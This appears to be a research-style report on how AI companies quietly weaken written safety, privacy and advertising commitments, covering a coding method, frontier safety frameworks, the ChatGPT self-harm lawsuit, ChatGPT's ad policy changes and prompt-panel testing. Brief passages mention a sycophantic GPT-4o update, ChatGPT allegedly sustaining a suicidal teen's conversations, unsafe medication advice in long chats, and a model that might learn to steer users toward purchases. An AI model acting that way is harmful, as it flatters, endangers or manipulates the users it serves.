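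| Cause | What it predicts | Observable sign |
|---|---|---|
| Short tests | Weakening where money or approval comes first and harm later | The company defends a change with user ratings or a few weeks of data |
| Shifting standards | Many changes that staff sincerely consider minor | Announcements compare each version only with the last, and cite the lack of incidents |
| Weak competition | Weakening that users notice and dislike | Usage stays steady after an unpopular change |
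| Strong competition | Fewer warnings and refusals, and less testing | Rivals make similar changes within months, or the company cites a rival |
| Backlash | Quick and often partial reversal of visible changes | Complaints spread beyond specialist media within days |
| Litigation | Slow reversal, sometimes of hidden practices | Subpoenas, complaints and newly released internal documents |
| Advertisers' caution | Stricter rules on disturbing content, but not on privacy | Advertisers pause spending or demand control over where ads appear |
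| Rivals selling restraint | Stronger protection that customers can see | A rival advertises a safeguard and writes it into its terms |
| Long-run measurement | Reversal of changes that lose money over time | The company reports results from a holdout group or from tests lasting months |

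## Tracking changes in companies' written commitments

Comparing versions of a policy helps a forecaster only if they count changes the same way every time. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu sets out a method for this and applies it to the safety frameworks of seven AI developers. Most of the method also works for privacy policies, OpenAI's Model Spec and the policy on advertising in ChatGPT, which has its own changelog.

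### From two documents to a list of changes

Microsoft's safety framework is a small example. In the February 2025 version, Microsoft promised an explicit discussion "every six months" of how the framework might need to improve. In the February 2026 version, it changed the interval to "at least every twelve months".

1. Save every version of the document, with its date and anything the company published about the revision.
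2. Split each version into single commitments. A commitment is a statement that the company will, may or does follow some practice. Definitions, descriptions of risks and reports of past tests don't count.
3. Match each old commitment to the passage in the new version that covers the same subject, even if it has moved to another section. If nothing matches, check the company's other documents. Then look for commitments that appear only in the new version.
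4. Code each commitment as retained, strengthened, weakened, removed, relocated to another document, or added. Microsoft's promise is weaker, because the discussions can now happen half as often.
5. Check each material change against the company's own account. A change is announced if someone who read only that account would learn that this commitment changed and in which direction. It is partially announced if the account names the commitment or its general area but not the direction, and silent if the account doesn't point to it at all.

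Microsoft's changelog mentioned "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". Readers could not tell from this that the discussions had become less frequent, so Zhu coded the change as partially announced. It is safer to finish step 4 before reading the company's account, because a persuasive explanation can make a weakening look like a clarification.

### Saving old versions

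Companies don't always keep their old documents online, and they sometimes change a document without giving it a new version number. Zhu found nine such changes. Most of them only fixed typos or links, but by late March 2025 Meta had deleted the words "match or" from the statement of what its framework covers. After that, the framework covered only models that exceed the most capable existing ones. Anthropic keeps a changelog for a separate compliance document but has withdrawn the three earlier versions, so outsiders can't check the changelog against them.

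The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine fills many of these gaps, and Zhu took 14 files from it. It saves pages at irregular intervals, so it may show only that a change happened between two dates. Starting in September 2023, Open Terms Archive's volunteer-run collection on generative AI checked 141 documents from 48 services twice a day, but it lists December 1, 2025 as its last day of tracking. Forecasters who need a complete record for 2026 should therefore save their own copies. The Midas Project, a nonprofit, runs AI Policy Watchtower, which logs edits to AI companies' policies, including unannounced ones. According to Zhu, it doesn't measure how common unannounced edits are.

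Researchers need an archive to track policy changes because they can't rely on companies' notices to users. Open Terms Archive's *Toward a framework for classifying platform policy update disclosures* (2026) examined 14 updates at YouTube, Facebook, LinkedIn and TikTok, and seven of them came with no advance notice. The study chose its examples for variety, so this proportion is not an estimate of how often platforms update policies without advance notice. In one case, YouTube removed colloidal silver from its list of harmful substances in October 2025, and the only source the study cites for the change is the archive.

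### Weaker verbs, shorter lists and missing numbers

Zhu ranks verbs by how firmly they bind a company. "Must", "will" and plain statements of current practice are at the top, followed by "intend to" and "aim to", then "may" and "consider", and finally "recommend". A company that doesn't do what it described has broken a promise if it wrote "will", but not if it wrote "may".

| Change | Earlier version | Later version |
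|---|---|---|
| Weaker verb, Google DeepMind, 2025 | The argument that a model is safe "will be updated" | It "may be updated if deemed necessary" |
| Weaker verb, xAI, 2025 | xAI would notify law enforcement "immediately" | "We may notify" |
| Shorter list, Google DeepMind, 2025 | Monitoring after release draws on misuse incidents, further tests, statistics and updated threat models | "Post-market monitoring" |
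| Missing names, Google DeepMind, 2025 | Three named councils | "Appropriate governance function" |
| Missing number, xAI, 2026 | A dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on a test called MASK | General criteria for acceptable risk |

Dropping items from a list matters because outsiders can use the list to decide what to ask for. Under Google DeepMind's earlier wording, someone could ask whether it had reviewed misuse incidents, whereas almost any monitoring would satisfy the later wording. However, Zhu treats a list as part of the commitment if it is introduced by "including", so dropping an item is a material change, but as illustration if it is introduced by "such as".

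Outsiders can check whether a threshold has been reached if it is defined with a number. When Google DeepMind removed the "2x" benchmark from its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, it said in its announcement that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria and found most of these changes when xAI and Google DeepMind revised their documents during the study. The revisions lowered both companies' scores on several criteria. xAI also dropped a commitment to have outside experts test its safeguards by trying to break them. Stelling and colleagues allow that some of these unexplained changes may correct badly designed commitments. Zhu counted 17 weakenings and 10 strengthenings in the same xAI revision.

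### The silent revision rate

Zhu's main measure is the share of material changes that a company does not identify in its own account. Let *M* be the number of material changes in a revision, *S* the number that are silent and *P* the number that are partially announced.

Strict rate = (*S* + *P*) / *M*

Lenient rate = *S* / *M*

Zhu found 42 material changes to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework between the beta version of December 2023 and version 2 of April 2025. OpenAI announced 18 of them, partially announced 14 and did not announce 10. The strict rate of unannounced changes, which includes the partially announced ones, is (10 + 14) / 42, or 57%. The lenient rate is 10 / 42, or 24%. One of the 10 unannounced changes was to a commitment to keep enabling "external research and government access". Version 2 keeps only an optional clause on third-party evaluation, and none of the twelve items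 in OpenAI's changelog mentions this.

Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions. Companies had published some account of the revision for eight of these pairs, which contained 392 material changes. Of these changes, 252 (64%) were silent under the strict reading and 118 (30%) under the lenient reading. The two readings differ on 134 changes, for which the company named the general area but didn't say what had happened to each commitment.

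Across all twelve pairs, 75% of the changes to existing commitments (230 of 306) weakened, removed or relocated them. This figure excludes 173 new commitments, 57 of which Meta added in a single revision. Counting every addition as a strengthening lowers the share to just under half of all material changes. Neither figure shows whether the frameworks got worse overall, because the counts don't reflect how much each commitment matters.

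Under the strict reading, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings, and the pattern held in seven of the eight pairs. Under the lenient reading, the gap nearly disappears, at 33% and 30%. Companies were therefore about as likely to mention the general area of a weakening as of a strengthening, but less likely to make the direction of a weakening clear. Zhu draws no conclusion about intent, since changelog writers may just be keener to describe what they added.

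Anthropic's account of version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy ran to more than 14,000 words, yet 67% of the changes were silent under the strict reading. A redline, a copy with every edit marked, works much better. In one redlined Anthropic revision that Zhu traced, the redline marked all five material changes, while the changelog and version history left two of them silent under the strict reading. But the redline didn't show whether those two changes made the commitments stronger or weaker.

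Forecasting whether a particular commitment will weaken is more useful than forecasting whether the next revision will weaken any, because all twelve revisions in Zhu's counts weakened, removed or relocated at least one commitment. On average, a revision did this to about 43% of the earlier version's commitments, based on about 540 commitments in total. The share ranged from 2% in two of xAI's revisions to 81% in Anthropic's version 3.0. The average is probably too high for a minor update, because it excludes Anthropic's smaller, redlined revisions. In the one redlined revision that Zhu traced separately, only 4 of 60 commitments weakened.

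### How far to trust the figures

The study's biggest weakness is that no second person coded the documents independently. Zhu wrote the rules and settled the disputed cases, while Claude, Anthropic's AI model, helped with the first round of coding. Other runs and versions of Claude then checked the results. They agreed closely with Zhu on which changes were material and on the direction of each change. They agreed much less on whether a company had announced a change, scoring about 0.6 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The usual minimum for even tentative conclusions is 0.667. Models from one family may also make the same mistakes, so agreement between them may be weaker evidence than agreement between people.

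The strict rate is more robust than the lenient one. When Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%, while the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%. Both rates depend on how the coder divides the text. If each section counts as one unit, the strict rate falls to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

Using Claude to help judge Anthropic's own documents also creates a conflict of interest. Claude's involvement doesn't seem to have made Anthropic look good, since 93% of the changes to existing commitments in version 3.0 were weakenings. Without Anthropic, the overall share of weakenings is 67%.

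The figures also cover only what companies write, which may not match what they do. In addition, companies that promise little have little to weaken. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic's framework the highest score of the twelve, 34%, and Cohere's the lowest, 8%. A forecaster who counted only weakenings would rate a company that never made a commitment above one that made it and then withdrew it.

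### How Anthropic loosened its promise to pause

Anthropic took two steps to loosen its promise to pause. In version 1.0 of its policy, from September 2023, it committed to pause training or delay release whenever it could not meet the safety requirements for a more capable model. In version 2.0, from October 2024, it said it would instead "act promptly to reduce interim risk" if it could not put the required safeguards in place immediately. Zhu found no mention of this change in Anthropic's account of the revision.

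Until version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on February 24, 2026, Anthropic kept a narrower promise to pause training if a model became capable enough to need stronger security than the company had in place. Under version 3.0, it promises to delay only while it has a significant lead over competitors and lacks a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risks.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the new approach: tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had been slow to act on AI safety, and a single company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements. On the last point, it cited a report in which the research organisation RAND found that the highest standard of protection against model theft was "currently not possible". Anthropic added nonbinding public safety goals that it will grade itself on. It also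 added reports on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances.

Anthropic's revision counts as a weakening because the company's promise now applies in fewer situations and the new reports don't require Anthropic to stop. Whether it was also a correction depends partly on whether Anthropic would have kept its old promise. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* argues that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow, but raises the concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken theirs. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes the revision as abandoning many commitments, including one not to proceed when that would be dangerous.

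Even this long explanation left out at least one change. In version 3.0, Anthropic also dropped its promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards but did not yet have clear thresholds.

### Commitments that depend on rivals

Version 2 of OpenAI's framework allows the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a system with "High" or "Critical" capabilities without comparable safeguards. OpenAI considers these two levels dangerous enough to require safeguards. OpenAI announced the clause in its changelog, so it doesn't count towards the silent revision rate. The clause still matters a great deal for forecasting because it lets OpenAI loosen its safeguards later without revising the document again.

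Other companies' policies have similar clauses. Stelling and colleagues found that version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's policy allows the company to consider how much risk a model adds compared with competitors' models when deciding whether to release it. Before version 3.0, Anthropic's policy said the company might lower its required safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has an appendix on commitments related to competitors, as does *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July.

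There is a reasonable case for clauses that let a company relax its safeguards when a rival releases a powerful model with weaker ones, since a company that holds back alone may lose customers without making anyone safer. But these clauses also let one company's weakening justify another's. Forecasters should therefore treat such a release as an early sign that any company with this kind of clause may weaken its own safeguards. They should also record the clause as a weakening when it first appears, even if the company never uses it.

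### xAI's revisions without explanation

xAI revised its framework four times between February 2025 and June 2026, and Zhu found no changelog, announcement or other account of any of these revisions. They contained 88 material changes, of which 43 were weakenings. One of them replaced a numerical condition for releasing a model, the MASK score, with general language about acceptable risk.

These changes don't raise the overall silent revision rate, because Zhu calculates it only for revisions with an account. A company could therefore avoid a bad score by explaining nothing. If all 88 changes counted as silent, the strict rate across the twelve pairs would rise from 64% to 71%. Rankings that use this measure should put companies that publish no account in a separate group at the bottom.

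### Privacy policies of AI companies

Tao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models*, collected 74 versions of privacy policies from nine AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Mistral. A program compared each version with the next, sentence by sentence. It ignored identical sentences and paired each remaining old sentence with the most similar new one. It recorded a modification if the pair's similarity score was above 0.5 and a deletion otherwise. It counted unmatched new sentences as additions. This produced 3,463 edits, which two of the researchers sorted by topic.

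The program is good at finding changes but can't identify which ones matter. Mistral once said it used "best practices" to filter personal data out of its training material, and later changed this to "good practices", a nearly identical wording that commits it to less. Tao and colleagues didn't code whether each edit strengthened or weakened a commitment, so their study doesn't show how often edits weaken commitments.

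Their examples include both improvements and setbacks. xAI once treated everyone under 18 as a child, then lowered the limit to 13. In its European policy, OpenAI changed "we may aggregate" to a plain statement that it does, then restored the "may". But after Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI published documents explaining how it trains its models and how users can opt out.

Some edits are harder to classify. OpenAI replaced references to California's privacy law with "local law", which is vaguer but can also cover residents of other states. Companies also increasingly move details into separate documents. In February 2025, xAI moved its section on European privacy rights to an addendum. Someone who compared only the main policy would wrongly record the section as removed, but the move still matters because users now have to find a second document. Zhu found eight relocations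 in safety frameworks, six of which were unannounced.

The timing of the edits helps somewhat with prediction. Tao and colleagues found that companies often changed their privacy policies around the time they launched products. Changes took longer after regulators acted. OpenAI expanded its policy about a month after the Italian ban, and xAI added a section for Europe nearly three months after Irish regulators went to court over its use of personal data. The researchers present these patterns as correlations, based on only 18 events. Still, it is worth saving a copy of a company's privacy policy before a planned product launch.

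### The dispute over ChatGPT's self-harm rules

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. On October 22 they added an allegation that the company had weakened its rules on self-harm before his death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Relaxed Self-Harm Safeguards Before Suicide, Suit Says* (2025). The *First Amended Complaint*, filed by the family's lawyers at Edelson PC, quotes three versions of the rules.

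| Date | Instructions to ChatGPT, as quoted in the complaint |
|---|---|
| July 2022 | Refuse requests for content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts acts of self-harm" |
| May 2024 | Help users feel heard, encourage them to seek support, provide crisis resources, and "not change or quit the conversation" |
| February 2025 | "Try to prevent imminent real-world harm", and do not encourage or enable self-harm |

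The family alleges that in May 2024, five days before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI gave up a clear rule so that people would keep talking to ChatGPT. They also allege that the company weakened its rules again in February 2025 by leaving self-harm off its list of disallowed content. Jay Edelson, one of their lawyers, told TIME that the instruction to continue the conversation contradicted the instruction not to enable self-harm.

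OpenAI declined to discuss the details of the case but said it continuously refines its systems to protect users better, according to eWeek's *Lawsuit Alleges OpenAI Relaxed ChatGPT Guardrails Before Teen’s Death*. When the family first sued, the company said its newer model, GPT-5, had made significant progress on sycophancy and emotional reliance. Fortune (2025) reported that it also promised stronger safeguards for long conversations.

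The quoted wording supports part of the family's account, since the May 2024 rules replaced a simple refusal with an instruction to continue the conversation. But the complaint describes the 2022 rule as a ban on any discussion of suicide, while the quoted text covers only content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm. The 2024 rules also added crisis resources, and Edelson PC acknowledges elsewhere that these rules included an instruction to refuse self-harm requests. The 2024 revision therefore counts as a weakening with a flag under the convention for mixed changes.

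The February 2025 revision is harder to code from excerpts. Removing self-harm from the list of disallowed content looks like a weakening, but even by the complaint's account, the rule against encouraging or enabling it remained. A coder would need both versions in full to decide whether that rule still bound ChatGPT as firmly as before.

The complaint also links the February revision to a sharp rise in Adam's use of ChatGPT, from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 by April. The timing is consistent with that link but doesn't show that the new wording changed ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation gets longer, and this could have happened under either set of rules. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to give the same long conversations to the model from before and after the revision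 and compare its answers.

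## ChatGPT's advertising rules since February 2026

OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT on February 9, 2026. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher there for two years, resigned the same day and warned in The New York Times that the company might not keep to its advertising rules. Most evidence about weakened safeguards comes from people looking back at a known outcome. Hitzig made her prediction when the ads began, and outsiders can check it against the changelog OpenAI has since published.

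### The prediction and the promises

Hitzig wrote that "the first iteration of ads will probably follow those principles", but she worried that later ones would not. Her reason was that OpenAI was building a business that "creates strong incentives to override its own rules", according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026). People had told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs because they thought it had no ulterior agenda. She feared that advertising would turn those confidences into a means of manipulation, though she did not object to ads as such. She suggested paying for free access with profits from other customers, or giving independent bodies real power over how OpenAI uses people's data.

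OpenAI argues that ads pay for access. Fidji Simo, an OpenAI executive, wrote in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) that ads would let more people use ChatGPT with fewer limits or without paying. Sarah Friar, the finance chief, told a panel in Davos that the company's mission was "not for the benefit of humanity who can pay", as Bloomberg's *OpenAI CFO Defends Ads in ChatGPT as ‘Strong Business Model’* (2026) reported. Two years earlier, Sam Altman, the chief executive, had called ads a "last resort", according to Tangermann's *Another OpenAI Researcher Just Quit in Disgust*. The argument has some weight, because the models are expensive to run and many people can't afford a subscription. Hitzig answered that companies have other ways to fund free access.

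Simo set out five principles in January. Leaving aside the general one about OpenAI's mission, they come to these promises:

- Ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers.
- Ads are always separate from the answers and clearly labelled.
- OpenAI keeps conversations private from advertisers and never sells them users' data.
- Users can turn off personalisation and clear the data used for ads, and OpenAI will always offer a way to avoid ads, including an ad-free paid tier.
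- OpenAI does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT and puts users' trust before revenue.

In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI said the first test would show ads only to logged-in adults in the United States on the Free plan and the cheap Go plan. Accounts that belonged to under-18s, or that OpenAI predicted did, would have no ads. Ads would also not be eligible to appear near "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics".

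OpenAI did not present these conditions as permanent. It described the topic restriction as applying "during our test" and said it would expand as its safeguards matured. Its list of what would "always remain true" covered only independent answers, private conversations and meaningful control. OpenAI could therefore loosen the conditions without breaking its word, so judging whether users have less protection than in February requires checking the conditions as well as these principles.

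### The changelog from v1.0 to v1.7

OpenAI published its advertising policy in March, about a month after the ads began, and had revised it seven times by November 20. The table covers every entry in the changelog of OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026), coded the same way as the safety frameworks.

| Version | What OpenAI changed | Code | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| v1.0, March | First publication | Starting point | |
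| v1.1, April | Ended the default block on ads in medical, legal and financial advice contexts | Weaker | The rule covers fewer conversations |
| v1.2, May | Added a section on how it reviews ads and handles violations | Stronger | More disclosure, and stated practices that outsiders can hold it to |
| v1.3, July | Added rules for advertisers and listed eligible health and finance categories | Stronger | New duties for advertisers |
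| v1.4, August | Stated its position on housing and job listings | Clarification | OpenAI describes no change of policy |
| v1.5, August | Permitted ads for legal services in the US | Weaker | A barred category became eligible |
| v1.6, September | Spelled out its right to decline ads that conflict with its principles, business interests or competitive position | Clarification | Mostly protects OpenAI |
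| v1.7, November | Gave more detail on placement and advertisers | Clarification | OpenAI describes the policies as existing ones |

That makes two weakenings, two strengthenings and three clarifications. The codes for v1.3 and v1.7 depend on OpenAI's description of its changes. If the policy allowed fewer kinds of health or finance ads before July, v1.3 should be coded as mixed. Under the November text, a passing reference to a sensitive subject does not necessarily exclude ads from a conversation, and a fictional or educational framing does not automatically permit them. If OpenAI added either rule in v1.7, that revision changed the policy. Comparing the saved versions would settle both questions.

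The April revision was the most important change. OpenAI called it "a more precise approach" and said that sensitive conversations would stay off limits. The old blanket block probably kept ads away from many harmless questions, such as how often to replace a toothbrush, so the change may partly have corrected an overly broad rule. But users bear the added risk, OpenAI earns more when more conversations are eligible for ads, and it published no figures on how many harmless conversations the old rule had blocked. The new protection also covers less than the old one. The change therefore counts as a weakening, even though OpenAI announced it.

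On March 26, less than seven weeks after the ads launched, OpenAI reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and said that users dismissed few ads, but it gave no numbers. The following month it loosened the placement rule. Seven weeks is probably too short a test to show whether people have begun to doubt the advice next to an ad.

The August revision concerned who may buy ads. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* reported on August 12 that, as of August 10, the policy still barred ads for legal advice and court-related work. By the end of the month, OpenAI allowed licensed professionals in the US to advertise legal services, including immigration and personal injury work. OpenAI says these advertisers "may" have to prove that they hold a licence.

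Weakening both rules allowed ads that weakening either one alone would not have. For example, a law firm's ad can now appear when someone asks ChatGPT how to register a trademark. Until April, the placement rule kept all ads out of such conversations, and until August, the rule on buyers kept out law firms.

OpenAI has not corrected its launch post. It added updates in March, May and August but kept the original sentence about sensitive or regulated topics. People who read only that post would think ads still never appear near questions about health, and a forecaster who saved it every month would have recorded no change in this rule.

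### Protections that remain or grew

The rules on vulnerable users address much of what Hitzig feared. OpenAI does not place ads in conversations that show unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT. It also keeps ads out of conversations about significant mental distress or about a sensitive health condition of the user, a relative or a close friend. The same applies to conversations about personal vulnerability, including grief, loneliness, coercion, unstable housing, urgent legal trouble and serious financial hardship.

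These rules work only if OpenAI's systems recognise when they apply. OpenAI considers, among other things, whether the user has disclosed something sensitive. Someone who writes that they are three months behind on the rent should see no ads. If the same person asks only how personal loans work, a loan ad may well appear, because OpenAI allows approved US lenders to advertise personal loans.

OpenAI also keeps ads away from many other subjects, including political advocacy, weapons, gambling, armed conflict and self-harm crises. It says these restrictions help advertisers avoid unsuitable placements, so the restrictions are probably fairly safe from commercial pressure. Advertisers have less reason to support the rules on vulnerable users, since a lender might pay a lot to reach someone short of money.

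OpenAI has expanded its checks on advertisers since the spring. Advertisers must accurately state who they are and who owns them, and provide a website or public profile that OpenAI can review. Companies that collect customers' details for another business must disclose this first. OpenAI still bans political ads and ads for dating apps, alcohol, gambling and debt settlement, and it generally prohibits medical ads outside the US.

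Automated systems do most of the reviewing, and OpenAI sends some decisions to people, depending on severity, confidence or risk. OpenAI doesn't publish the confidence level at which it rejects an ad. That threshold may matter more than the written policy, as with Meta's scam ads.

Plus and Pro subscribers still see no ads, but OpenAI has promised only "a paid tier that's ad-free". The Go plan, which costs $8 a month in the US, already carries ads, and *ChatGPT Shows Ads* points out that OpenAI left open the possibility of ads on other paid tiers. OpenAI could put ads in Plus without breaking its promise, as long as Pro stayed ad-free. At launch, it let Free users opt out of ads if they accepted fewer daily messages.

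The promise about answers is the hardest to check. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes how OpenAI chooses ads using models and code separate from those that generate answers. One model interprets the conversation and nominates ads, an auction sets the price and position, and another model writes a neutral introduction to each ad. This design should make it hard for an advertiser's bid to alter an answer directly, but it would not prevent slower effects. For example, if OpenAI trained the answering model on signals that rise when people shop, the model might learn to steer conversations towards products. There is no evidence that OpenAI does this, but its policy documents aren't enough to rule it out.

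### Changes outside the advertising policy

The advertising changelog omitted several changes. OpenAI had limited the February test to logged-in adults, but in the week of April 21 it began showing ads to logged-out users, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI's privacy policy now lets advertisers send purchase data* (2026). Digiday's *‘Expand thoughtfully’* confirmed in May that US advertisers could reach them. This weakened the original condition and may also have weakened the protection for children, since OpenAI described its age check as applying to accounts, and logged-out users aren't using an account.

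OpenAI changed its US privacy policy on April 30. When OpenAI announced ads in January, the policy ruled out sharing personal data for "cross-contextual behavioral advertising", as quoted in Infinity Compliance's *OpenAI’s Privacy Policy and Ads Principles seem at odds*. Such advertising targets people on one site based on what they did on another. The April version keeps the statement that OpenAI does not sell personal data, but allows the company to share limited data with marketing partners unless users opt out.

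OpenAI shares this data to promote its own products on other companies' sites, not to help other companies advertise in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's help page, the data includes cookie IDs, IP addresses, scrambled versions of email addresses or phone numbers, and information such as whether someone has signed up for the free tier. A spokesperson said OpenAI does not share conversations with marketers, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI expands user data sharing as ChatGPT ad ambitions grow*. The change still counts as a weakening, because OpenAI replaced a plain commitment with an opt-out. WIRED's *OpenAI Enables Marketing Cookies by Default for Free ChatGPT Users* reports that the new default applies to free users.

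The April policy also allows OpenAI to receive data from advertisers, including purchase records. If someone sees an ad for a tent in ChatGPT and later buys the tent, the shop can tell OpenAI. PPC Land notes that earlier versions did not mention this, but judges that OpenAI's January promises remain "intact in letter". That seems fair, since the promises concerned only what advertisers learn from OpenAI.

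Ad targeting has also become more precise. In February OpenAI promised "guardrails to prevent narrow ads targeting". By August it offered advertisers geographic targeting and custom audiences, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026). In online advertising, a custom audience is usually a list of people the advertiser already knows, such as past customers. Whether custom audiences conflict with the February promise depends on how small they can be, and OpenAI gave no minimum size when it announced the feature.

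Personalisation seems to have stricter rules in some countries than in the US. In the February test, OpenAI matched ads to the topic of the conversation, past chats and earlier interactions with ads, and users who disliked this had to change their settings. At the end of August, Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* that in some countries OpenAI chose ads from the current topic, rough location and type of device, and would ask users to opt in before it used anything more. Pogorelec did not say which countries, but ads had just launched in 31 in Europe, and OpenAI had updated its *Europe privacy policy* (2026) on August 24. European privacy law is a likely reason for the difference. If so, the stricter default is little evidence of what OpenAI would do in countries without such a law.

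### More advertisers and larger ads

The ad business grew quickly while these rules changed. Annualized ad revenue reached $100 million by late March and $1 billion by August 31, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) and an earlier company statement. These figures project the pace at the time over a full year, so OpenAI had not earned $1 billion from ads.

In October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* said that over 100,000 advertisers had used the platform and that ads were available in 89 countries. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* put the total at 83, but it also reported 63 countries in September and 26 new ones, which add up to 89.

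Until October, ChatGPT's ads consisted mainly of a company's name, logo and link in a section marked "sponsored" below the conversation. On October 5, OpenAI announced ads with product pictures, to appear while users wait for ChatGPT to generate an image, starting in the US. The ads stay visually distinct from the user's image, according to gen-ai.news' *OpenAI is sticking more ads in ChatGPT* (2026). Schoon (2026), in *ChatGPT is adding new ads*, describes them as filling the processing time between prompts. Later that month, OpenAI widened its standard desktop ad and made multi-image ads available to all advertisers, according to Schwartz's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Gets Wider Ads, Multi-Image Ads Expands, Expansion & More* (2026).

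Larger ads don't necessarily weaken OpenAI's promise to label ads and keep them separate, since a big picture of a tent may be easier to recognise as an ad than a line of text. The new position deserves more attention, because someone waiting for an image has nothing else to look at. In January OpenAI said it planned to start with ads at the bottom of answers, where people could read the answer and stop. A test like Yard's for Google would show whether people can tell the new ads apart from ChatGPT's own output.

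### How often ads appear near health questions

The best-known figures on ad frequency come from SE Ranking, a company that sells tools for tracking ads in ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. On July 23, SE Ranking collected 50,006 commercial prompts in the US, and ChatGPT showed an ad on 25.94% of them. The rate was 28.69% for healthcare prompts. Search Engine Journal describes the study's method and limits.

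SE Ranking's data does not show that OpenAI broke its placement rules. SE Ranking chose prompts with a commercial purpose and did not publish the list, so the healthcare category may consist largely of questions about buying things. It does not measure how often ads appear in personal health conversations, which OpenAI's rules protect. The rate for news and politics was similar, at 28.76%, but many of those prompts asked about newspaper subscriptions. All the data comes from a single day after v1.1, so it can't show whether ads near health questions became more common.

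SE Ranking's finding on ad relevance may be more useful. It found that 14.35% of ads matched their own prompt no more closely than a random one. The share was 2.6% for pets and 54.2% for news and politics. If these figures are right, OpenAI often shows ads with little connection to the conversation, although it says it looks for relevant ones. A forecaster could repeat this measurement every few months with a fixed list of prompts.

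### Claude and Google's AI Mode

Anthropic ran Super Bowl commercials the day before ChatGPT's ads began, with the slogan "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude." The commercials showed irritating ads interrupting people's private conversations with an AI. Altman replied that OpenAI would obviously never run ads that way.

Anthropic's pledge is much easier to check than OpenAI's principles, since a single ad in Claude would break it. Anthropic would also have to abandon its pledge all at once and in public, whereas OpenAI can loosen its rules a little at a time. That should make small weakenings less likely at Anthropic, but it doesn't protect users if the company decides it needs the money. A forecaster should also check whether Anthropic's terms of service contain the same commitment.

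Google already sells ads in AI Mode. In SE Ranking's data from June 30, ads appeared on 2.64% of healthcare searches there, less than a tenth of ChatGPT's rate in July. This comparison is weak because SE Ranking chose its AI Mode searches for having triggered text ads in ordinary Google results, and collected them 23 days before the ChatGPT prompts. The healthcare figure is also based on only 91 ads. The ad labels in AI Mode may soon change if Google adopts the grouped heading it was testing in October.

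OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in October and kept expanding its ads. It might have slowed that expansion if large numbers of ChatGPT users had left for Claude. Anthropic's campaign may still have discouraged OpenAI from doing something worse, but that effect would be hard to detect.

### How the prediction has fared

Hitzig was right about the first ads, as far as the published rules show. OpenAI's February conditions were stricter than its principles required, and the company began weakening its rules in April.

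Her worry about later versions has only partly come true. OpenAI still publishes all five principles, and none of the changes plainly contradicts them. It loosened the conditions and commitments around them, including the block on certain advice topics, the limit to logged-in users, the ban on legal ads and the statement about sharing data. Each of these four changes gives OpenAI more places to show ads, more advertisers or better marketing, which is consistent with the incentive she described but doesn't prove that the incentive caused them. OpenAI had said from the beginning that it would expand, and a company that starts with very cautious rules will tend to relax some of them even if it means well.

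Whether a forecast made in February was right depends on the exact question, because OpenAI loosened at least one published limit on ads within three months but had not withdrawn any of its five principles by early December. Hitzig set no deadline and did not define what would count as breaking the principles, so her prediction can still come true but can never be shown to be wrong.

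## Testing whether an assistant's behaviour has changed

OpenAI's changelog shows how the company has rewritten its advertising rules, but not whether ChatGPT answers a question about chest pain differently than it did in February. To find that out, someone has to ask each version the same set of questions, called a *fixed prompt panel*, and compare the answers. Testing has to start early, because companies retire old models and nobody can test them afterwards.

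### Choosing the questions

For each safeguard, a panel should include questions that the assistant ought to refuse or answer with a warning, and similar questions that it ought simply to answer. Testers can then distinguish a weakened safeguard, such as when the assistant starts helping people forge prescriptions, from a correction, such as when it only stops refusing to explain how prescriptions work.

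A panel can detect changes only in the behaviour it covers. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy when it released its flattering GPT-4o update, so it is worth including some questions about problems nobody is worried about yet.

The wording of the test prompts has to stay the same too. In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) described each of 19 mental-health cases as a clinician, a relative and the patient might. Models recommended seeing a professional in 95% of answers to the relative and patient versions, but in only 66% of answers to the clinician versions. Someone who rewrote the prompts in more clinical language halfway through a test could easily mistake the resulting drop for weakened safeguards.

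Testing with single questions misses failures that appear later in a conversation. In *TAF-MED* (2026), a test of medication advice for people who said they meant to treat themselves, 61.4% of the conversations that began with a safe answer later included an unsafe one. A panel should therefore include some conversations with scripted follow-up questions, with every answer scored.

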